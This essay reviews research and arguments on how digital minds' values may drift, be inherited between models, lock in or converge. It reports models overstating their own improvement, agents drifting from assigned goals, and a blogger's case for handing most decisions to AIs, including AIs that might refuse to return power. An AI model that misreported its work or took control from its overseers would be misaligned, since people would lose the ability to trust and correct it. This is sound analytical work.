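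Human generations overlap. Grandparents teach children while still voting themselves, and their deaths eventually make room for people with other views. Generations of digital minds could overlap for ever or not at all. An owner might switch off every copy of an old model on the day its replacement arrives, changing a whole population's values overnight and leaving nobody to object. Or old minds might never retire, and if they changed their views as rarely as American adults do, they could keep their mistaken views for a very long time. People in 2130 could also restart a stored model from 2030, tell it what had changed, and ask what it thought. No human society has been able to do this, and it would test moral progress much better than guessing what an ancient Egyptian would say about us.

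Parents and governments have always tried to shape the values of the young, with mixed results. Developers have more precise tools, and training a model on as few as 6,000 examples of insecure code can change its character, though such changes are not always intended. With better tools, a society could correct a moral mistake in a week that might take humans a century to correct. An owner could also use these tools to stop digital minds from objecting to a mistake, without correcting it.

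### What models inherit from their teachers

When one model learns from another's output, it can inherit preferences that nobody can see in that output. Cloud and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before training.

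Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their tests, it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student but not when they adjusted all of the student's internal numbers. It also depended on how a conversation began. In one case, a student whose teacher loved wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training, but in only 13 percent when the experimenters left out the standard opening instruction.

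Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect when adjusting all of a student's internal numbers, though in a very small model, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They also varied how closely teacher and student were related. When both began as the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the control group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When they had different random starting points and read their training data in different orders, only 19 percent did, with a typical gain of less than one point. So preferences can pass between lineages, but they pass much more easily within one.

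Inheritance of this kind is also inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. The transfer doesn't require lists of numbers either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, although only two of the five tested passed strongly.

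In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's liking for owls would last through ten generations. They trained three copies of a model until each named owls in every answer about animals. Each copy then produced numbers, and a fresh copy of the original model learned from them before producing new numbers for the next copy to learn from. The share of answers naming owls fell to 56 percent in the first generation and 21 percent in the tenth, while the original model never named them in 300 answers. After the first generation, each one lost, on average, about a tenth of the previous generation's share.

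The preference could also persist without showing in the model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's usual opening instruction, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as its owl-loving ancestors' had. Adding this difference to the original model made it name owls. A developer who tested only the model's answers could have concluded that the preference was gone. These results may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. Another lineage failed at the first step because its teacher kept answering in words.

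*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied tendencies such as flattery and malice, which are closer to moral views than a liking for owls is. The researchers gave a first model a persona or belief, then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the rare cases where they grew, the models usually became less coherent. However, training that repeatedly rewarded a model for preferring its own answers could reliably strengthen a trait, unless each generation started again from the original model.

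Developers can limit how far values drift by starting each generation from the same original model. This works like the pull towards a centre that Graham sees in moral fashion. But it also discards anything good that previous generations learned, whereas building on the latest version keeps both the lessons and the errors.

None of these experiments gave a model a reason to change its values. A student model that comes to like owls by training on lists of numbers has been given no argument for liking them. If moral attitudes pass between models in the same way, some of the apparent agreement among digital minds will come from shared ancestry, and the number of minds that agree will be poor evidence that they are right.

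Training on other models' text may also remove unusual views. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds that rare words and phrases disappear first when a simple language model learns from a body of text, writes a replacement for it and learns from that in turn. The same could happen to opinions. If one text in a thousand defends an unpopular moral view, such as opposition to slavery in 1688, and the next model learns from a random sample of 1,000 texts, there is a 37 percent chance that the sample contains no defence of that view. A view defended in one text in ten is practically certain to appear.

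According to earlier research reviewed in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), developers can prevent much of this by adding new text to the old instead of replacing it. In the paper's own experiments, where several models learned from a shared pool of text, drift was slower when one model wrote a large part of the pool. The copying model predicts faster drift in that case, so the copying model's numbers for ten lineages illustrate what could happen and are not a forecast. These studies also concern wording, and a model can stop using a phrase but keep the idea it expressed.

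### Models in groups

Digital minds will also influence each other while they work, as adults do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two random players each chose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Players remembered their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about fifteen rounds, and groups of up to 200 took about as long.

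Some letters won far more often than chance would predict, even with models that showed no preference for any letter at the start. In a version with only Q and M, one model's first choice was M 51 percent of the time, which is no different from chance. By the third round it chose M 56 percent of the time, because its response to failure depended on which letter it had tried first. Players that failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases, but those that failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent, so the groups tended to settle on M.

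Ashery and colleagues then added players that always chose the letter the group had rejected. The share of these players needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In an earlier experiment with humans, it was about 25 percent.

The choice of letter is arbitrary, but whether a society keeps slaves matters a great deal, and people can give reasons against doing so, so the game is a better guide to manners than to morals. Still, it shows that a developer could test every model separately, find no bias, and release a population that moves predictably in one direction. If digital minds settle any serious question in this way, two percent is a small enough share for someone to buy.

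Something similar happens when models pass a text along a chain. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, started with 20 texts by humans and had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from them for 50 steps. They then fitted the line

final property = *I* + *s* × initial property

to measures such as how positive or how offensive the text was. If *s* is near one, differences between the starting texts survive. If it is near zero, all the chains end up in about the same place, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The pull was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for offensiveness than for length. Offensiveness is closer to values than a letter of the alphabet is, but a model can write politely about a terrible policy.

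An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can also drift from its goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel, and found that all of them tended to drift more under pressure to abandon their goal. More recent agents resisted such pressure in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where they kept trying to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. The experimenters had assigned these goals, so the agents were more like new employees copying a predecessor's bad habits than people whose values had changed.

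### Models that revise themselves

Digital minds may get some control over their own values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tried a modest version of this by letting six models write their own standing instructions, which a model reads before every conversation. A model could draft a version, test it on a copy of itself, then adopt it and continue or declare the work finished. In some of the 54 runs, Stroganov asked the model to make itself better or happier, and in others he gave it no goal.

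Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in all six models' instructions, even in a run of more than a hundred versions. No model that was free to choose its own goal wrote of domination or deception. However, the wording kept changing, and the presence of these values in the instructions does not show that the models acted on them. The models' underlying training also stayed the same throughout, so the habits it produced could have brought the instructions back to these values whenever they drifted. A mind that could edit those habits might be less stable.

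Many of the revisions made no difference to the model's answers. GPT-4o described one new version as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly swapped adjectives. Stroganov tested 20 of its changes by generating answers with the instructions from before and after each one, then having the model judge them without knowing which was which. The model had no reliable preference in any case. For GPT-5.1, the judge preferred the older version eight times and the newer one three times in 18 comparisons. A mind can therefore report steady improvement when it has stayed the same or got worse, and its successors could do the same with their morals. This kind of comparison is a useful check, though a judge with the same moral blind spots would miss the same mistakes.

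### Whether values could become permanent

Rulers have often tried and failed to make their values permanent, because founders die, officials disobey and foreign armies invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. An emulation of the founder or an AI system could preserve the founder's values, with error correction to guard against changes. AI officials who shared those values would run the founder's institution, and if they disagreed about what the values required, they could consult a fresh copy of the original mind. If the institution also dominated the world, it would face no outside rivals. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years or longer, though they don't claim that this is likely.

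William MacAskill's 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes other ways values could last. People might live indefinitely, make their own preferences permanent, or design the next generation to share them. None of these requires a single world government.

Lock-in is plausible only if the yearly chance of collapse is extremely small. An institution with a constant 1 percent chance of ending each year lasts a century on average and has about one chance in 23,000 of reaching a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk must be below about one in 1.4 million. Error correction could make corrupted files that rare, but it's much less clear that anything could do the same for rebellions, wars and the institution's own bad decisions.

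The meaning of stored values could also change even if the file doesn't. The First Amendment to the American constitution has kept the same wording since 1791, but judges now apply it to films and websites. A fresh copy of the founder could rule on new cases, but its answer might depend on who explained the case, and the officials would decide what it heard.

Learning could also undo value lock-in. An institution needs minds that can learn if it is to deal with a new disease or weapon, but such minds may come to doubt their instructions. Restoring earlier copies would end the doubts but also remove the new skills. A world government could perhaps accept that loss, but one power among several would risk falling behind. So although competition threatens to corrupt values, it would also make bad ones harder to lock in.

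### Culture that no longer needs people

Humans could lose their influence on values without anyone seizing power or fixing values in place. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that culture has served human interests tolerably well partly because it could not exist without humans. A song or a moral code survives only if people remember it, repeat it and teach it to their children. A custom that killed or disgusted everyone who adopted it would soon disappear, though customs can still be terrible for many of the people who follow them.

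AI systems could weaken this dependence in steps. First they would write more of the stories, news and arguments, because they do it faster and more cheaply. Then they would choose what each person sees, and many people would come to prefer them as company. Finally they would produce much of the culture for each other. An idea could then spread because AIs repeat it, whether or not it helped humans. Each step might be popular, since people would get better stories or more patient company.

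People would also lose a way to protest. In the 1790s many British families stopped buying sugar from slave plantations, which put pressure on the trade because the trade needed customers. A boycott by humans would matter much less in an economy and culture that mostly served machines.

One reply is that companies would still make culture for humans as long as humans had money, and that AI systems that learned from human writing might keep some human tastes. Both would slow the process down. It is also unclear how bad the result would be. If digital minds matter morally, a culture that suits them has value even if humans find it dull. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI culture being worthless. A culture that isn't tied to the welfare of any mind, human or digital, may spread without being good for anyone.

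### Training models on moral change

A milder form of lock-in might already be possible. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems learn today's moral mistakes from human data and then reinforce them in the people who use them. They want systems to learn how moral views change, so that they don't hold their users back. To test methods for this, they collected texts from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each century, 18 in all, to stand in for the people of that time. They asked each model more than 5,000 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and used the answers to represent its values as 19 numbers.

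The project sets three tasks. The first is to keep up with values as they change from century to century, and the second is to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, an AI system and the stand-in for humans learn from each other, and the score depends on whether this moves the stand-in towards the values that later centuries held.

Elaborate extrapolation from past changes did not consistently predict later values better than simply following each century's values. Depending on the training method, it scored higher (29.5 against 23.3 on the project's scale) or slightly lower (30.1 against 31.7). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and admit that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts are in English, and Llama 3 was trained on plenty of modern writing before any medieval texts, so it does not represent thirteenth-century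 values very well.

A better test could help distinguish random drift from change with a direction. If values took independent random steps, this century's values would be the best forecast of the next century's. Under the same condition, assuming that the latest change would repeat would make the typical error about 41 percent larger. A method that reliably forecast values better than assuming no change would therefore be evidence that moral change has some pattern.

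The project scores a prediction by how close it comes to the values of later centuries, so a high score would not be evidence that the pattern is progress. Englishmen became much more involved in the Atlantic slave trade between 1500 and 1700. A system trained on texts from 1500 would have scored higher if it had predicted that later generations of Englishmen would come to accept the trade.

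## Whether moral reflection leads different minds to the same views

Even if digital minds changed their values only after learning facts and weighing arguments, they might reach views that we would reject, or end up disagreeing with each other as much as humans do. The hope for moral progress therefore depends on convergence, where different minds reach the same moral views from different starting points.

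Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues in detail against expecting convergence. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to bring that future about. This standard is demanding because they believe only a small range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People could still reach one of those futures if they all aimed for it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead them to do so.

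### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this shows little, because such things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist thinks a woman's life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure, and a preference theorist thinks it goes well if she gets what she wants. Both would vaccinate her against measles. But if they could redesign her mind, the hedonist might give her constant pleasure and almost no desires, and the preference theorist might think this had ruined her life.

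Two moral views can also agree on what to do first, such as curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, but disagree about what to do later. People may eventually face a choice where the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other. Advanced technology would bring that choice sooner.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are bound to be close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree would be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people towards the same views, which is the point in dispute, since walkers heading for the same town would end up together. But it does show why we can't infer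 from people's similar views today that they would agree after much more reflection.

AI could let people reflect for much longer and correct their factual mistakes. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may differ only over whether relatives would pressure the sick, and better evidence could settle that. But people could also choose AI advisers with different training, and some might modify their own minds. So people's starting points and ways of reasoning could grow further apart even as they came to agree on the facts.

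### Wanting the good, whatever it is

A woman who gives a tenth of her salary to a guide-dog charity might have either of two motives. She may want blind people to have dogs and believe that this is the best use of her money, but keep giving even if she learned that it was not. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de re*, because she cares about a particular thing. Or she may want whatever is best, and switch to another charity if convinced that it did more good. This is wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone who cares only about particular things has little reason to follow an argument that leads away from them.

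Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most people are mainly attached to particular things. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of reflection he could no longer justify favouring her over strangers, but he will probably still buy it. People might choose AI advisers who broadly share their outlook, as politicians do when they choose advisers. A patient adviser could explain the arguments for a surprising conclusion, but an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may have no effect in an afternoon. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

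Some people hope that once the very rich have bought everything they want for themselves, even a slight wish to do good might direct the rest of their money. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument, but the amount today's billionaires donate doesn't support it much. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival does.

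All this evidence concerns humans, and developers could try to train digital minds to want whatever is best. Anthropic attempts something like this in its written principles for its Claude models, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval. Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good according to a "true, universal ethics", if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they developed in ways people endorse. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the ideals in the document itself, refined by reflection. But writing down this hope does not ensure that training will make Claude want what is best.

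### With and without moral truths

If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, different minds are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these minds would also be less likely to act on those beliefs. Such truths need not fit what people want, so most people could find them very strange.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong must give someone some motive to avoid it. If it must, people may avoid arguments that would change their behaviour, as some avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If not, people may accept that they ought to give and still keep the money.

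If there are no objective moral truths, there is less reason to expect convergence. On the simplest antirealist view, calling one future better than another just means that you prefer it. People's preferences conflict, so society can't converge on all of them. A more careful antirealist could say that the better future is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection, but would then have to say what makes reflection ideal. It would be odd to doubt that any moral view is objectively correct but insist that one way of reflecting is. If people choose their own ways of reflecting, they may differ on how much to trust their intuitions, how far to depart from their present values, and whether to remove every inconsistency.

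Agreeing on a moral theory would still leave many choices open. If two people both became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that no human could have. One might fill a galaxy with minds that feel something like the joy of music, and the other with minds in a calm state that has no name. Each might think the other had wasted nearly the whole galaxy. Shared human tastes would not help them much, because those tastes developed within a tiny range of possible experiences. With many such questions, even a small chance of disagreeing on each would make agreement on all of them unlikely.

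How much this matters depends on how close the agreement has to be. Someone who hopes only that our successors will be happy, keep their promises and refuse to torture anyone could be content with either galaxy. There is also reason to expect rough agreement on some rules, because minds that want different things still gain from living in a society where others don't rob them or break agreements, at least while they have roughly equal power. Reflection might therefore lead minds to similar rules for living together but leave them divided about what to do with the future.

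Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same moral view. If something else led humans to the same view, such as much better arguments for it, it would probably influence other minds too. If that is right, replacing humans with digital minds would reduce the chance of convergence less than it seems. But this reasoning is weaker if we need only rough agreement, because shared human feelings might be enough to produce that.

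Some plans for AI depend heavily on people agreeing. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, quote his condition that it applies only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". If reflection led people to different views, an AI that followed this volition would have few instructions. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* warns against relying on universal moral agreement and prefers a variety of AIs that watch and cooperate with each other and with humans. Their trainers would try to give them more coherent versions of the trainers' own moralities.

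Trade could produce a good future without agreement. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, so each group gets nearly everything it wants. Trade works less well if the groups compete for the same things, like two religions that each want every temple for their own god. Threats are another danger, because someone who doesn't care about animals could extort resources from people who do by threatening to mistreat animals. Still, considerations like these made MacAskill more optimistic. He used to think the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

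### The case for handing over power

Bentham's Bulldog shares much of this pessimism about humans and concludes that AIs should make most of the important decisions. He would first want strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims. They should be good at philosophy, sometimes hold moral views that people don't, and remain willing to revise them. Their preferences should change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current systems. Before they take over most decisions, they should also be far more intelligent than humans and have made good decisions about smaller matters, such as running a company.

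He would want these AIs to act on any moral truths they discovered. If they discovered none, they should act on a compromise between the views that humans would hold after reflection. In his example, half of humans would end up wanting the greatest total wellbeing. Another 30 percent would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20 percent would think that a new life is good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. The AIs would then decide as a parliament in which each view had a matching share of the seats. But these shares depend on how people reflect, so whoever chose the method of reflection would partly determine how the seats were divided.

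One objection is that the AIs might reach conclusions humans find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people could keep the solar system for ordinary human values and let AIs decide what to do with distant galaxies, which most people have no plans for. This would satisfy many people, though not if the AIs used the galaxies for something horrifying. He also warns that humans left to themselves might mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds, so an alien future could still be better than one left to humans.

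He then argues that we have reason to do what we would want if we were wiser. A man about to drink poison has reason not to drink it, because he would not want it if he knew what it was. But this man already wants to live, so the new fact helps him get what he wants. Reflection that changes a person's basic aims is different. For example, a mother who learns that ideal reflection would make her care about all children equally has not learned that she is failing her own child.

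Bentham's Bulldog would answer that moral truths are by definition worth caring about, and that few people believe in them without wanting to follow them. People who don't believe in moral truths may fear that reflection removes things they love from their values for the sake of consistency. He says that if consistency isn't worth that loss, AIs that are good at philosophy should not insist on it either. That seems too quick, because if nothing independent of our attitudes settles how much consistency matters, an AI could reason perfectly well and still care more about it than the people it acts for.

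### If evolution distorted human morality

The worry about alien conclusions assumes that human moral views are a good standard. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments for doubting this. If you learned that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that produces this belief, you would no longer have a good reason to hold it, though it might still be true. Some philosophers think evolution was like the pill, because it favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

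Some of these arguments apply only to particular values. One is that we favour our own species because of tribal tendencies, which would give us no reason to think that humans matter more. Dale and Saad describe a similar possibility for digital minds. People might be biased against them because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, and an AI that copied human values closely would then copy the bias.

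More ambitious versions of this argument apply to all moral values, but if they succeed, they leave us with nothing to aim for. We could tell an AI to follow the true morality, whatever it is, but our belief that this is a good instruction is also a value judgment that evolution may have distorted. An antirealist might reply that moral facts depend on our attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do, and that evolution shaped those attitudes. Dale and Saad doubt that this removes the problem entirely, because evolution may also have influenced our views about what morality is.

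They do not claim that any of these arguments is sound, and philosophers disagree strongly about them. But even a modest chance that one is right should make us less confident that similarity to humans is a good goal. It should not make us confident of the opposite, because looking strange to us does not by itself make a value more likely to be correct.

A digital mind could also apply this kind of argument to itself, since it would know that humans had shaped its values and that humans often influence others' values in ways that have little to do with truth. Even a good argument could then lead it too far. An AI that learned to reject favoring one's own species as tribal might also stop thinking that friends and family deserve special concern. Or it might seek out the arguments most likely to give it values that were easier to satisfy.

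Dale and Saad therefore want AIs to err towards changing their values too little. People can correct an AI that is slow to accept a good argument, but a powerful AI that wrongly decided that human lives don't matter might leave nobody to correct it. But if an AI ran a society that mistreated billions of digital minds, being slow to accept that they mattered would prolong the harm. Dale and Saad accept that preferring inaction makes less sense where inaction is itself dangerous, as when driving on a motorway.

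### Freezing values or letting them change

Bentham's Bulldog responds to people who fear alien conclusions by arguing that, over a very long time, values will either stay roughly the same or change. Keeping them the same would require lock-in, which he thinks would be terrible. If they change, the future will be alien to us anyway, so it would be better for careful reflection to guide the change.

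The dilemma covers every outcome, but it doesn't distinguish enough between the ways values could change. AIs could propose small changes, humans and digital minds could approve them together, and both could reverse the ones that turned out badly. This process would give people more chances to notice mistakes, but it would not keep values close to ours indefinitely. If each generation kept 95 percent of the values it inherited, less than 5 percent of the original values would remain after 60 generations.

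Suppose AIs propose 100 changes to a society's values, 60 good and 40 bad. If the society adopts them all permanently, 60 percent of the changes it lives with are good. If it later reverses three quarters of the bad ones and, by mistake, a sixth of the good ones, 50 good changes and 10 bad ones remain, so 83 percent are good. This requires someone to recognise bad changes after they have happened. A society that has decided some group doesn't matter may see nothing to correct. Members of the group could object if they were free to, and people could also consult stored minds from before the change, though those minds might simply be out of date.

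In practice, Bentham's Bulldog supports some of this. He wants humans to make important decisions with advice from AIs at first, then hand over power gradually as evidence accumulates that the AIs are reliable. If the handover comes early, he would like a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. But such a process would not help much if the AIs controlled the police and the power supply and refused to obey it.

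He opposes permanent shared control because he thinks it would make decisions worse. If a beginner could veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, Carlsen would play less well. But people don't agree on what makes a future good the way chess players agree on what counts as winning. People who veto a decision about their own lives may also know something the expert doesn't about how it affects them. The comparison is better when the decision mostly affects others. Humans might veto an expensive reform that would help digital minds or wild animals, even if it was clearly right, so digital minds would need a share of the control too.

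Dale and Saad propose a more cautious parliament, made up of AIs with different training and moral outlooks. It could act only when its members largely agreed. An argument that misleads one member may fail to mislead the others. Dale and Saad suggest a test using three copies of GPT-4. One would argue as a utilitarian, another as a believer in strict moral duties, and the third from common-sense morality. The experimenters would give them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. They would not know that the person was hypothetical. If any member voted no, the parliament would do nothing.

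To use invented figures, if each member had an independent 20 percent chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if each had an 80 percent chance of accepting a good reform, the reform would pass only 51 percent of the time. The protection also depends on the members making different mistakes, and three copies of one model might well make the same ones, whatever roles they were playing.

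Slow, reversible change under shared control is therefore possible, and the dilemma is no reason to reject it. It would be hard to maintain, because a government or company that skipped the votes could act faster than its rivals. It would also need protection against lock-in, because any group that could block all change could freeze values just as a dictator could.

### Checking an AI's moral philosophy

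The case for handing power to AIs depends on their being good at moral philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He judges current models to be worse at philosophy than doctoral students in the field but better than most undergraduates. This judgment rests on his impression of their answers, and a clever answer may still be wrong.

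Experiments on related abilities help only a little. Some of Stroganov's models judged their own improvement poorly, which is a bad sign, but he did not measure moral insight. Ajayi and colleagues did not measure it either. They tested consistency, and a model with terrible values could pass their test, just as a slaveholder could apply the same cruel rule in every case.

Examiners can check an AI's mathematics by checking its proofs, but they have no agreed list of moral truths against which to check its moral philosophy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests starting with human philosophers, who would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning and not on whether the philosophers agreed with their conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and the process would repeat. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. According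 to Forethought's summary of an interview with the blogger, Moorhouse doubts that this repeated grading would work well enough. One problem is that errors could accumulate. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of choosing a better philosopher and not just a more persuasive one, the chance of 20 correct choices in a row would be only about 36 percent.

Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose between methods of reasoning without first deciding which moral answers are right. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason differently, with some relying more on intuition and others preferring simpler theories. They would see which did best in subjects where people can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about morality. But a method that works for forecasting may not work for ethics. Two AIs could predict elections equally well even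 if one thought pain didn't matter. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an AI might need the right moral intuitions as well as good methods.

He also suggests looking for agreement between AIs with different training. But most models learn from similar human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as agreement among minds with a shared ancestor is. If evolution distorted human morality, even AIs from rival companies could inherit the same distortion.

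Human examiners may also reject moral progress because it looks strange. Forethought's summary mentions the danger that people would select against weird moral conclusions and lock in something mediocre. For example, an examiner in 1700 might have marked down an AI that condemned slavery. Rewarding unusual views would not solve this problem, since most of them may be wrong.

Researchers could test whether reflection leads minds to the same views without judging which views are right. They could start many copies of the same AI with the same values, give them the same arguments in different orders, and compare the conclusions they reach. If some copies came to favour creating as many happy minds as possible and others came to oppose it, the order of the arguments would have influenced the result, and nobody should treat either answer as a discovery. If all the copies agreed, researchers could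 repeat the test with AIs that started from different values. Wide agreement would be encouraging, but it could still come from a bias shared by all the AIs.

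## Whether human values would have changed as much anyway

Nobody can promise that digital minds, or even our own great-grandchildren, will reach moral views we would accept. Many people who welcome AI successors therefore argue that changing values are no special objection to digital minds, since human descendants would also have come to differ from us.

### Two versions of the comparison

Hanson thinks we should accept from AIs the kind and degree of change that humans would have undergone without them. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he points out that people let their grandchildren have different values and practices but demand far more conformity from AIs. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he explains why he expects our descendants to soon have values very unlike ours, even if nobody builds an AI. Anthropologists have shown that human culture is very flexible, and over the past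 100,000 years cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) uses the comparison against a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. As he paraphrases them, we can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and most things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson answers that selection and culture also shape human descendants, so by the same reasoning any large group of changed descendants would kill the weaker people who had stayed the same. He thinks the argument therefore proves too much. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that we know roughly what people want from seeing hundreds of human generations, but nobody has seen what the descendants of a powerful AI want.

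Barnett developed his version in a discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, had offered a toy model in which a million possible sets of values fit humanity's broad moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's own. An AI that shares human values gives each of these thousand equal weight, so Shah's get one part in a thousand. An unaligned AI picks *S* of the million sets at random. It has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of picking Shah's, and if it does, it gives them a weight of 1/*S*, so on average they get one part in a million. Anyone who already holds particular values therefore loses heavily if the successors' values are a fresh random draw.

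Barnett asked whether Shah felt the same about the next generation of humans, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it may be as fragile among humans as among AIs. Barnett concludes that people who fear AI successors for this reason should worry almost as much about ordinary generational change. If they want to preserve the present generation's values, they should try to keep its members alive, which in practice means caring mainly about people who exist now.

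Shah replied that he expects to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs. He also thought that someone who fears value drift could spread their values instead of keeping everyone alive. His first reply is good for the near future but may not help in the long run. If, to use invented numbers, each generation of humans keeps 90 percent of its predecessors' values and each generation of AIs keeps 50 percent, then after five generations 59 percent of the original values survive among humans and 3 percent among AIs. After a hundred generations, almost nothing survives among either. Humans would keep a lasting advantage only if something stopped their values from drifting past a certain point.

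### If human drift is bad too

Even if human values would drift as far as those of digital minds, it would not follow that we should accept both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that future humans would drift until their world was worthless by our standards. He says that anyone who wants the future to have value would then have reason to influence future humans more, rather than to worry less about AIs.

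Hanson answers that our ancestors didn't prevent the changes that led to us, and that we should be glad they didn't. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that nobody replaced them with people who had different values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that we had not interfered. He would instead ask whether the ancient Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they had not made us more like themselves. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes and thinks the Greeks would dislike many of our values. If he is right, it would be strange for us to follow their example of not interfering.

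Carlsmith is nevertheless uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. Barnett adds that a worldwide regime strict enough to prevent all drift might be worse than the drift. So the comparison is more useful as a warning about how much control it would take to stop values from changing than as a reason to be content however they change.

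### Whether biology limits human values

Grace suggested to Hanson that AIs could have any values, whereas humans can't because they are a particular kind of biological creature. Hanson replied that anthropology shows human values can vary enormously. Mowshowitz sided with Grace. He would be mostly content if a civilisation filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, though they are not his own, and he attributes this to how biological humans work.

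Both sides have some evidence. The cultures that anthropologists describe differ greatly about gods, marriage and war, but people in all of them feel pain, get hungry and need other people to raise them. If, in the earlier example, such needs permanently fixed 30 percent of human values, those values would survive any number of generations. But the values that biology preserves may not be the moral ones. A Roman could love his children and still own slaves, so shared biology makes future humans easier for us to understand but doesn't make them decent.

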